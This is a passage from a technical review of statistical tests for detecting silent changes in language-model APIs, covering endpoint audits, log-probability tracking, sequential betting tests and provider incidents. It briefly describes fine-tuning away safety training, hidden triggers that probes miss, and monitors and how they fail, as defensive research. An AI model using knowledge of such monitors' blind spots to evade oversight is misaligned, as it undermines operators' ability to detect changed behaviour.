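Those substitution experiments compared characters instead of tokens because different models divide text into different tokens. Comparing characters makes subtle changes harder to detect. For 8-bit Llama-3 8B, it reduced power from 79% to 30%, but using 50 replies per prompt raised power to 96%.

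Gao and colleagues also tried unequal sample sizes, keeping 250 replies from the altered model while increasing the reference sample from 250 to as many as 10,000. This raised power slightly, which is consistent with the earlier result that extra reference outputs can at most halve the spread of the statistic. The experiment varied the total number of replies on one side, so it does not show how a set-level test behaves when the sets themselves differ in size.

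### An audit of 31 endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a single model served by one company. The endpoints covered nine companies and four Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. Companies often run these models at 16-bit precision, so a test counted as a rejection only if the endpoint's replies differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference at the 1% level. An endpoint failed if at least half of its repeated tests were rejections.

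Eleven endpoints failed, including all four from Perplexity. One of Perplexity's was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. Correcting for the use of several prompt lists leaves the total at 11 but changes which endpoints fail. Amazon's Llama-3 70B fails only with the correction and Replicate's only without it, so both are borderline.

At the most expensive endpoint, an audit cost between $0.14 and $0.93, depending on the prompts. One audit is cheap, but a customer who wants to know when a model changes has to pay for repeated audits.

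### Using probabilities instead of sampled words

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that costs less because it uses the model's probabilities directly. Before a language model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The method repeatedly sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records these log probabilities, then averages them for each token. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the old and new averages, and a permutation test gives the p-value.

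The log probabilities fluctuate even when the model is fixed, partly because a server processes each request together with others, so a permutation test is necessary. But they still contain far more information than sampled words. Suppose an update raises the probability of some token from 0.30 to 0.31. An operator who only counts how often the token appears needs about 33,000 replies from each version of the model to detect this with 80% power. The log probability rises by 0.033, so if its ordinary fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.02, ten readings from each version would usually be enough.

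Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare methods. It makes 58 variants of a model by fine-tuning it, deleting weights or adding noise to them, with changes ranging from tiny to drastic. They applied it to five models and measured each method's AUC, the probability that the method's statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

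| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| MMD with the Hamming kernel | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The advantage over the MMD test is clear, but the intervals for log probabilities and algebra questions overlap. The costs are based on sending each prompt once an hour at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. Each test uses ten new readings per prompt, so collecting a fresh sample at this rate takes ten hours. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't measure whether a test keeps to its intended false-alarm rate.

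The researchers then sent "x" every hour to 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, nearly one per endpoint per year. They reported a change when the statistic was above a fixed minimum and more than 12 standard deviations above its recent average, rather than using p-values. They had no independent record of real changes to check these against. Of the companies they asked, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

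The method's main limitation is that it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the responding endpoints returned on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models. A test of the first token can also miss changes that affect only later tokens, such as a setting that makes replies shorter.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

For APIs that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where the model's two best first tokens are almost tied. They call these border inputs. A model computes a score for every token, and a setting called the temperature determines how strongly it favours the highest. If d is the score of token A minus the score of token B, and only these two tokens matter, the probability of A at temperature T is

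$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

Suppose the tokens are exactly tied and a small update raises d to 0.01. At T = 1, the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.5025, which is practically undetectable. At T = 0.01, it rises to 0.73. As T approaches zero, the sensitivity at an exact tie grows without limit. If one token clearly leads, the sensitivity falls to zero, because the model gives the same answer before and after the update.

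Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and server fluctuations make near-ties behave like exact ones. To find border inputs, the operator sends short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce different answers. The operator then collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs and three new answers at every check.

The simplest rule, which reports a change if a token appears in only one of the two sets of answers, is unsuitable for so few new answers. If two tokens are equally likely, three draws all give the same token a quarter of the time, so a single unchanged prompt with such a tie would give a false alarm in about 25% of checks. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead average the difference in answer frequencies over the five prompts and vary the threshold.

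On an expanded version of TinyChange with nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year. The best black-box alternative at that price, an MMD test adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.61. It needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The $2.20 pays for all 15 answers every hour, so it isn't directly comparable with the $0.14 for one log-probability reading an hour.

They also searched 131 commercial endpoints and found border inputs on 78% of them. Separately, they monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list, checking once a day for 23 days, and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On January 29, 2026, the company began redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a newer and larger one.

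### Word counts and sentiment

A much simpler approach reduces each text to one number. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, asked five older OpenAI models for fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare features such as word count, sentiment and vocabulary. Its statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They did not run an MMD test for comparison.

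Word count was the most sensitive single feature. With 11,000 texts in each collection, it detected a 3% change in the mix of two models 97% of the time. With 22,000, it detected a 2% change 84% of the time. But the two models' texts differed greatly in length, averaging about 107 and 284 tokens, so these results don't show how well the method would detect an update that leaves text length unchanged.

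The figures may also be too optimistic. When the difference fell from 3% to 2% with 11,000 texts, the detection rate dropped from 97% to zero. With independent samples, the rate should fall gradually and stay at about 5% or more, since a test at the 5% level rejects that often by chance. The sharp drop suggests that the two collections shared most of their texts, which would remove much of the random variation present in a real comparison.

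Dima and colleagues also gave Llama 3 70B hidden instructions when asking it for book reviews. One told the model to ignore a statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". The average sentiment score fell from 0.58 across 3,000 reviews without the instruction to 0.42 across 3,000 with it, and the test easily detected the change. An otherwise identical instruction about the "brightest and happiest" model also lowered the score, to 0.48. The test correctly detected that the output had changed, but an operator could not have inferred the instruction's content from the direction of the shift.

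### Counting nearest neighbours

Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, propose a test for a large reference sample and a query sample of a different size. In its basic form, it pools the two samples, finds the nearest neighbour of each reference point, and counts how often that neighbour is also a reference point. With $n_1$ reference points and n points in total, random labels would give an average count of

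$$\frac{n_1(n_1-1)}{n-1}$$

A count well above this means that the samples occupy different regions.

In simulations with 250 points on each side, the MMD test with a Gaussian kernel was better at detecting a shift in the mean, while the nearest-neighbour test was better at detecting a more spread-out query sample. The nearest-neighbour test detects the extra spread because, in many dimensions, tightly clustered reference points are closest to each other, so the number whose nearest neighbour is another reference point rises from about 125 towards 250.

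If the new outputs are instead less varied than the old ones, the nearest neighbours of the old outputs are mostly new outputs. The count then falls, and a test that rejects only for high counts misses the shift. Gao and colleagues saw signs that Perplexity's replies were less varied than the reference. An operator could guard against missing such a shift by running the test in both directions and correcting for multiple testing.

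One language experiment compared scientific abstracts by people with abstracts by GPT-4. The test's large-sample formula did not keep the false-alarm rate at 5% in this experiment, so Zakharov and colleagues had to shuffle labels instead. Another experiment compared a model's internal representation of a prompt with that of its reply to detect unsupported claims. The new test had a higher AUC than MMD in five of six settings, by between 0.01 and 0.10. In the set-level model's terms, this experiment compares two individual sets of dependent tokens, not two collections of sets. None of the language experiments compared a model before and after an update.

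### When is a detectable change harmful?

All these tests ask whether outputs changed, while most operators care about whether they got worse. Gao and colleagues could compare the two questions on 20 programming problems from HumanEval, a benchmark that checks answers automatically. Across pairs of model versions, the MMD explained about 39% of the variance in the size of the accuracy difference. The results for Llama-3.1 8B show how far the two measures can diverge:

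| Version | Correct answers | Tests that rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's weights, 32-bit | 67% | 10% |
| Meta's weights, 16-bit | 39% | 2% |
| Fireworks | 68% | 100% |
| Azure | 72% | 29% |
| Amazon | 52% | 100% |
| Groq | 26% | 98% |
| Perplexity | 6% | 100% |

Fireworks failed the audit every time, although its accuracy matched the 32-bit reference. Semantic caching, which Fireworks said it used, may explain this. It reuses answers to similar requests, which could make repeated replies more alike without making them less accurate. The 16-bit version lost 28 percentage points of accuracy but almost always passed, because the audit accepted either precision. A customer who needed 32-bit accuracy would have had to exclude the 16-bit reference.

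The first row also shows a calibration problem, since the 32-bit reference failed 10% of the time at a nominal level of 1%. An excess of this size does not inflate the count of 11, because that count requires at least half of the tests to reject.

An MMD near zero does not prove that accuracy is unchanged, and a large one does not show which version is better. Some of the largest MMDs were between two versions that both solved fewer than 10% of the problems, because there are many ways to write incorrect code. One change found by log-probability tracking apparently came from how a company converted tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same. Gao and colleagues suggest that someone read the replies when the MMD is large, which is most useful for tasks without an automatic check.

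A change to Claude Code in April 2026 shows why an operator may need both kinds of test. Anthropic added an instruction to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. A word-count test could easily have detected the shorter replies, but Anthropic intended those. The instruction also reduced coding quality. Several weeks of testing had found no regression, but one evaluation in a broader set that Anthropic ran later showed a 3% drop.

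### Fixed prompts and the faults of 2025

Gao and colleagues, Dima and colleagues, and both groups that monitored APIs chose their own prompts. Zakharov and colleagues used existing datasets. Some of the prompts went to live commercial services, but none of these studies tested the replies that ordinary users received.

Three faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025 would have been difficult for such probes to detect. One was the Claude Sonnet 4 routing error described earlier, which affected only 0.8% of requests before it grew to a peak of 16%, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists a bug in Sonnet 4 that lasted from August 5 to September 4 and had a growing effect from August 29. Detailed user reports helped the company find the bugs, according to the log. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains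 recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

Under the dilution rule, a test that needs 250 replies when every reply is faulty needs about 9,800 when 16% are faulty and about 3.9 million when 0.8% are. A small daily probe might therefore have detected the fault in its final days, but it would have had almost no chance of doing so in the first weeks.

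About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Because the routing was sticky, the faulty replies clustered by session. A test that groups real traffic by session could use this pattern, but a probe that opens a new conversation for every prompt can't, because it collects only one reply from each.

The Claude Code faults of 2026 affected the coding product but not the API, so a probe sent directly to the API would not have detected them, however many replies it collected.

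### What a set-level test would add

None of these detectors is a set-level test. For fixed prompts, there is a good reason to prefer the kernel of Gao and colleagues, because stable differences between prompts cancel. In the quality-score example, suppose an operator collects ten replies to each of 25 prompts in both periods, and every score rises by 0.3. A comparison of means that shuffles replies within each prompt detects the rise more than 90% of the time. A comparison that ignores which prompts match and shuffles whole sets detects it about a third of the time, because its threshold must allow for differences between prompts.

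This advantage disappears with real sessions, which rarely repeat the same requests, so the set-level test is more clearly useful there. Researchers could start checking how it performs on language models with existing data. Gao and colleagues released about a million replies to 440 prompts from five models, in original and altered versions. A researcher could treat each prompt as a set, keep 50 replies per prompt on one side of the comparison and 5 on the other, and measure how often the test detects a shift when both sides come from the same model.

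## How can the test be run repeatedly on a live system?

Running the set-level test every day at the 5% level soon produces false alarms, even if each individual test is valid. If 30 daily tests are independent and the system never changes, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{30}\approx0.79$$

If the operator compares every day with the same baseline, the tests are not independent. Suppose each day has as many sets as the baseline, and the test compares means. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is then about 51%, but the expected number is still 1.5, so false alarms come in clusters. They cluster when the baseline mean is far off by chance. If the baseline mean is exactly right, the daily false-alarm rate is only 0.6%, but if it is two standard errors off, the rate is 22%.

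If today's alarm is false, the chance of another false alarm tomorrow is about 18% instead of 5%, so repeating the test tomorrow only weakly confirms today's alarm. A second baseline sample would be a better check.

### Correcting the threshold

An operator who plans K checks can run each at level α/K (the Bonferroni correction). The chance of any false alarm is then at most α, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This bound holds even if the checks share a baseline.

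For 30 checks at α = 0.05, a check flags a shift only if its p-value is at most 1/600. The permutation test then needs at least 599 shuffles and, if the groups are equal in size, at least seven sets in each. A check on a single new set needs 599 baseline sets. The correction also reduces power. In a comparison of means, if one test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a shift, the corrected test has only a 37% chance on a given day.

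The guarantee ends after the last planned check. To keep testing indefinitely, the operator could test day t at level α/(t(t+1)), since these levels add up to α. But with α = 0.05, the level on day 30 would be only about 0.00005.

Frequent checks with many shuffles can also be slow. Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022), in *A permutation-free kernel two-sample test*, estimate the witness function from half the data and compare its averages on the other half. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a statistic that is approximately normal when there is no shift, so a fixed threshold replaces the shuffles. For large samples, this is hundreds of times faster and only slightly less powerful. Repeated checks still need a correction, and normal approximations are least reliable at the very small significance levels the correction requires.

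### Calibrating on normal past windows

The operator can also compare today's statistic with its values on past days when the system was known to be working normally. The operator sets aside a baseline, computes the RMMD between it and each of 99 other normal days, and reports a shift if today's value is higher than all 99. If whole days are exchangeable, the false-alarm rate is at most 1% per day. This threshold accounts for ordinary differences between days, whereas a threshold set by shuffling single sessions would not.

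Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, use this approach on the queries that users send to a language model, to detect people trying to copy the model by collecting its answers. Their detector compares each window of 1,500 queries with 20 random reference batches of the same size and averages the squared MMDs. The threshold is the 95th percentile of 1,000 comparisons between normal batches.

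The detector raised false alarms on 0.3% of normal windows. It detected 59% of windows in which 5% of queries came from an attacker, and 94% when the share was 10%. The false-alarm rate was probably far below 5% because the threshold came from single comparisons, which vary more than averages of 20. But the normal windows were random draws from a fixed pool of queries, so the experiment doesn't show how often the detector would raise false alarms on consecutive days of real traffic.

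An operator can't interpret a difference without repeat runs under normal conditions. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated a fairness audit of commercial models and found that Claude's results had changed within five weeks. It repeated each audit only once, so it could not distinguish a real change from noise.

### Testing by betting

A sequential test lets the operator check the evidence after every new set and stop at any time. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, build one from the MMD. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. In round t, the bettor compares a baseline set $x_t$ with a new set $y_t$:

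$$W_t=W_{t-1}(1+\lambda_tv_t),\qquad v_t=f_t(x_t)-f_t(y_t)$$

The function $f_t$ is a guess at how the two collections differ. The kernel version uses the witness function estimated from earlier rounds, scaled to keep the payoff $v_t$ between −1 and 1. The bet $\lambda_t$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of wealth at stake. The bettor must choose both $f_t$ and $\lambda_t$ before seeing the pair.

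Under the null hypothesis, the two sets are interchangeable, so $v_t$ and $-v_t$ are equally likely. The expected payoff is therefore zero whatever happened before, and the expected wealth stays at 1.

The test reports a shift when the wealth reaches 1/α, or 20 for α = 0.05. To see why this limits false alarms, suppose the bettor stops betting on reaching 1/α. Every bet up to that point was fair, so the expected wealth after any number of rounds T is still 1. Wealth is never negative, and it is at least 1/α if the bettor has stopped. Therefore

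$$1\ge\frac1\alpha\,P(\text{wealth reaches }1/\alpha\text{ by round }T)$$

and the probability is at most α. Since T can be as large as we like, this bound covers the whole life of the test. It is a case of Ville's inequality.

For example, suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and the operator suspects that they have fallen. Let f be a set's mean score, and let the bet be 0.5 in every round:

| Round | Baseline set's mean | New set's mean | Payoff | Wealth |
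|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 × 1.25 = 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 1.25 × 0.95 = 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.19 × 1.20 = 1.43 |

At this average rate of growth, the wealth would pass 20 after 26 rounds.

The size of the bet affects how quickly the test detects a shift, but not its validity. If payoffs average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best bet is about 0.54 and the test needs roughly 220 pairs. Halving the average payoff roughly quadruples that number. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026), in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, note that common methods choose bets from past payoffs, including those from early, poorly estimated witness functions. They instead estimate the payoff that a witness function like the current one would give on each past pair, leaving that pair out of the estimate. This improved performance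 on a range of kernel tests.

Operators often want to monitor several categories of session at once, such as coding and translation. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways to combine the wealth from k streams. The Bonferroni approach reports a shift when any one stream's wealth reaches k/α. Averaging the wealths and reporting a shift when the average reaches 1/α is never slower, because one stream at k/α already brings the average to 1/α. Multiplying the wealths is faster when many streams have shifted slightly. For example, ten independent streams with a wealth of 1.5 each have a product of 58, which is enough to report a shift, although their average is 1.5.

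### Tolerating small changes

With enough data, any of these tests will detect trivial changes. In the quality-score example, suppose every set mean rises by 0.01, a fiftieth of the standard deviation of the latent means. A comparison of means would detect this 80% of the time with about 42,000 sets of 50 replies on each side, and a popular service could have that many sessions in a day.

The remedy is to choose a tolerance δ and test the null hypothesis that the distance between the two distributions is at most δ. An ordinary permutation test can't do this, because two collections that differ slightly are not exchangeable. A betting test can, by charging for each bet. If the kernel's largest value is 1, the scaling that Xu and colleagues use keeps the expected payoff at or below the distance divided by √2, so the operator can use

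$$W_t=W_{t-1}\left(1+\lambda_t\left(v_t-\frac{\delta}{\sqrt2}\right)\right)$$

with bets small enough to keep the wealth from going negative. As long as the distance is at most δ, the expected wealth cannot grow, so the same bound on false alarms applies.

If the sets are long and the outer kernel has H = 1, a rise of 0.1 in every set mean corresponds to a distance of 0.074. An operator who considers this rise harmless would subtract 0.052 from each payoff. A rise of 0.5 would still be easy to detect, because its distance is 0.36 and its best expected payoff is 0.26. But by the dilution rule, a fall of 0.5 in 16% of sessions has a distance of only 0.058. This is below 0.074, so the fall would also count as harmless, even though it might matter to the affected users.

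A tolerance on a specific outcome is easier to interpret. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, let θ be the change in accuracy after an update and δ the tolerance. Their procedure declares the update improved if it rejects θ ≤ δ, worsened if it rejects θ ≥ −δ, and negligible if it rejects both θ ≥ δ and θ ≤ −δ. Each of the four betting tests rejects when its wealth reaches 2/α, which keeps the chance of a wrong decision at or below α. Declaring a change negligible therefore requires evidence that it is small, not just a failure to detect it.

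### The first sequential audit of language model behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, describe their work as the first use of sequential testing to detect shifts in model behaviour. They send each prompt to an old and a new model and score both replies from 0 to 1. A neural network φ, trained on earlier batches of replies, takes the place of the kernel witness function. For old score b and new score b′, the wealth is multiplied by

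$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The distance is the largest difference in average φ that the network class can produce. If this distance is at most the tolerance ε, the numerator's expected value is at most 1 + ε. Since 1 + ε is no more than $e^\varepsilon$, the bets are never favourable under the null hypothesis.

In the first study, Richter and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from Llama 3 8B, Gemma and Mistral, saving ten versions of each along the way. They measured the toxicity of replies and set ε to zero. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes.

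When both sets of replies came from the same model, the test raised one false alarm in 72 runs, while a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test repeated after every batch of 25 raised four. There were too few runs to measure the difference well. Both samples also answered the same prompts, which probably made the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test less likely to raise a false alarm than it would be with independent samples.

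They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks, all of which made it more toxic. With ε set to 0.0038, the estimated effect of changing the sampling settings, the test detected the change in all five fine-tuned models. As they raised ε towards the actual distance for each model, the detection rate fell, as it should.

In the translation study, the tolerance was the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. The test detected the difference between Llama 3 8B and Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. With larger models, it detected no difference in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. The tolerance was much wider there because adding examples had improved the larger Llama model's translations almost to the level of the other model's.

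The results therefore depend heavily on ε, which is hard to set. For some models, the estimated distance kept growing as the network trained on more data, so the same ε can be strict or lenient depending on how the operator estimated it. The test can also miss isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never activate. It treats each prompt's pair of scores as one independent observation, so it is not a set-level test.

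### Later sequential audits

Since then, researchers have applied sequential tests to several related problems:

- **Substituted models.** A betting test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* detected full substitution after about 8 queries for a model from the same family and 17 for a distinct one. Honest services triggered the test in 0.45% of runs. In a harder case involving a change of temperature, it detected the change in under 1% of runs within 200 queries.
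- **Self-modifying agents.** *PACE* (2026) uses a betting test to decide whether an agent should keep an edit to itself. Accepting any edit that scored better led to false acceptances 33% to 53% of the time. The betting test made none and still accepted the one real improvement.
- **Billing.** *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a provider misreports the tokens it charges for.
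- **Searching for failures.** *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets an auditor choose each new test case in light of earlier results.

### When the change could come at any time

A betting test that starts long before a fault can lose most of its wealth while nothing is wrong. If the wealth has fallen to 0.01, it must grow 2,000-fold to reach 20. One solution is to add a new unit of wealth in every round:

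$$M_t=(1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda_tv_t),\qquad M_0=0$$

With the payoffs in the table above, M goes from 1.25 to 2.14 to 3.77. The guarantee is now about the average time to a false alarm. If nothing changes, the expected total is at most the number of units added, so a threshold of 1/α gives a false alarm after at least 1/α rounds on average. A threshold of 20 could mean a false alarm every 20 rounds on average. An operator who makes one bet a day and wants at most one false alarm a year on average needs a threshold of 365.

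The ordinary betting test also needs a new baseline set every round, so after a system is updated, the operator has to keep the old version running to generate them. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each new observation with the average over one fixed calibration set. The guarantee holds only in the limit as that set grows, but 30 observations were enough in the paper's experiments. An error in the calibration average affects every later bet, so a monitor designed to run for years may need a larger set.

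A test of the method used clinical notes drafted by an AI system at the University of California, San Francisco, with data from 60 days before and after a known model update. Monitors with a learned measure detected the update substantially faster than monitors with a fixed one. According to one version's written description of the change, doctors less often had to restructure notes or remove unnecessary content.

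A sequential test's false-alarm guarantee still depends on its independence assumptions. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) ran a related monitor on five real forecasting streams with no added faults. It raised an alarm in all 135 runs, although its nominal guarantee allowed for about seven. On exchangeable synthetic data, the same code raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. The alarms triggered automatic corrections that sometimes made the forecasts much worse. Before relying on any monitor, an operator should run the exact implementation on past normal data. If alarms change the system automatically, the operator should also limit the damage a false alarm can do.

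### Busy days and quiet days

Each daily batch is a collection of sets, and the number of sets varies from day to day. A threshold calibrated on past values doesn't account for this variation, although shuffling does. With 500 baseline sets, the upward bias of the RMMD is 4.3 times as large on a day with 20 sets as on a day with 100, so a threshold from busy days would cause false alarms on quiet ones. The operator should recalculate the past values using the same number of sets as today.

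In a betting test, a busy day contributes more rounds. Differences in set size can still make a bet unfair, but the operator only has to equalise the two sets in each pair, by cutting the larger to the size of the smaller. A set of 50 loses 45 outputs when paired with a set of 5, but only 10 when paired with a set of 40. This requires the same assumptions as cutting every set to a common size, but discards less data.

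On a day with little data, the test can detect a large shift but can't rule out a moderate one. With three new sets of 50 replies and 500 baseline sets, a comparison of means detects a rise of 0.5 about 38% of the time. The rise would have to be 0.84 to be detected 80% of the time, compared with 0.16 on a day with 100 new sets. When the test finds no shift, the operator should therefore also report the smallest shift it could have reliably detected with that day's data.

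Unlike separate daily tests, a betting test accumulates evidence across days without an alarm. But each pair can at most double the wealth, so a test that starts at 1 needs at least five pairs to reach the alarm threshold of 20. Three new sets on the first day therefore can't trigger an alarm, however bad the replies are.
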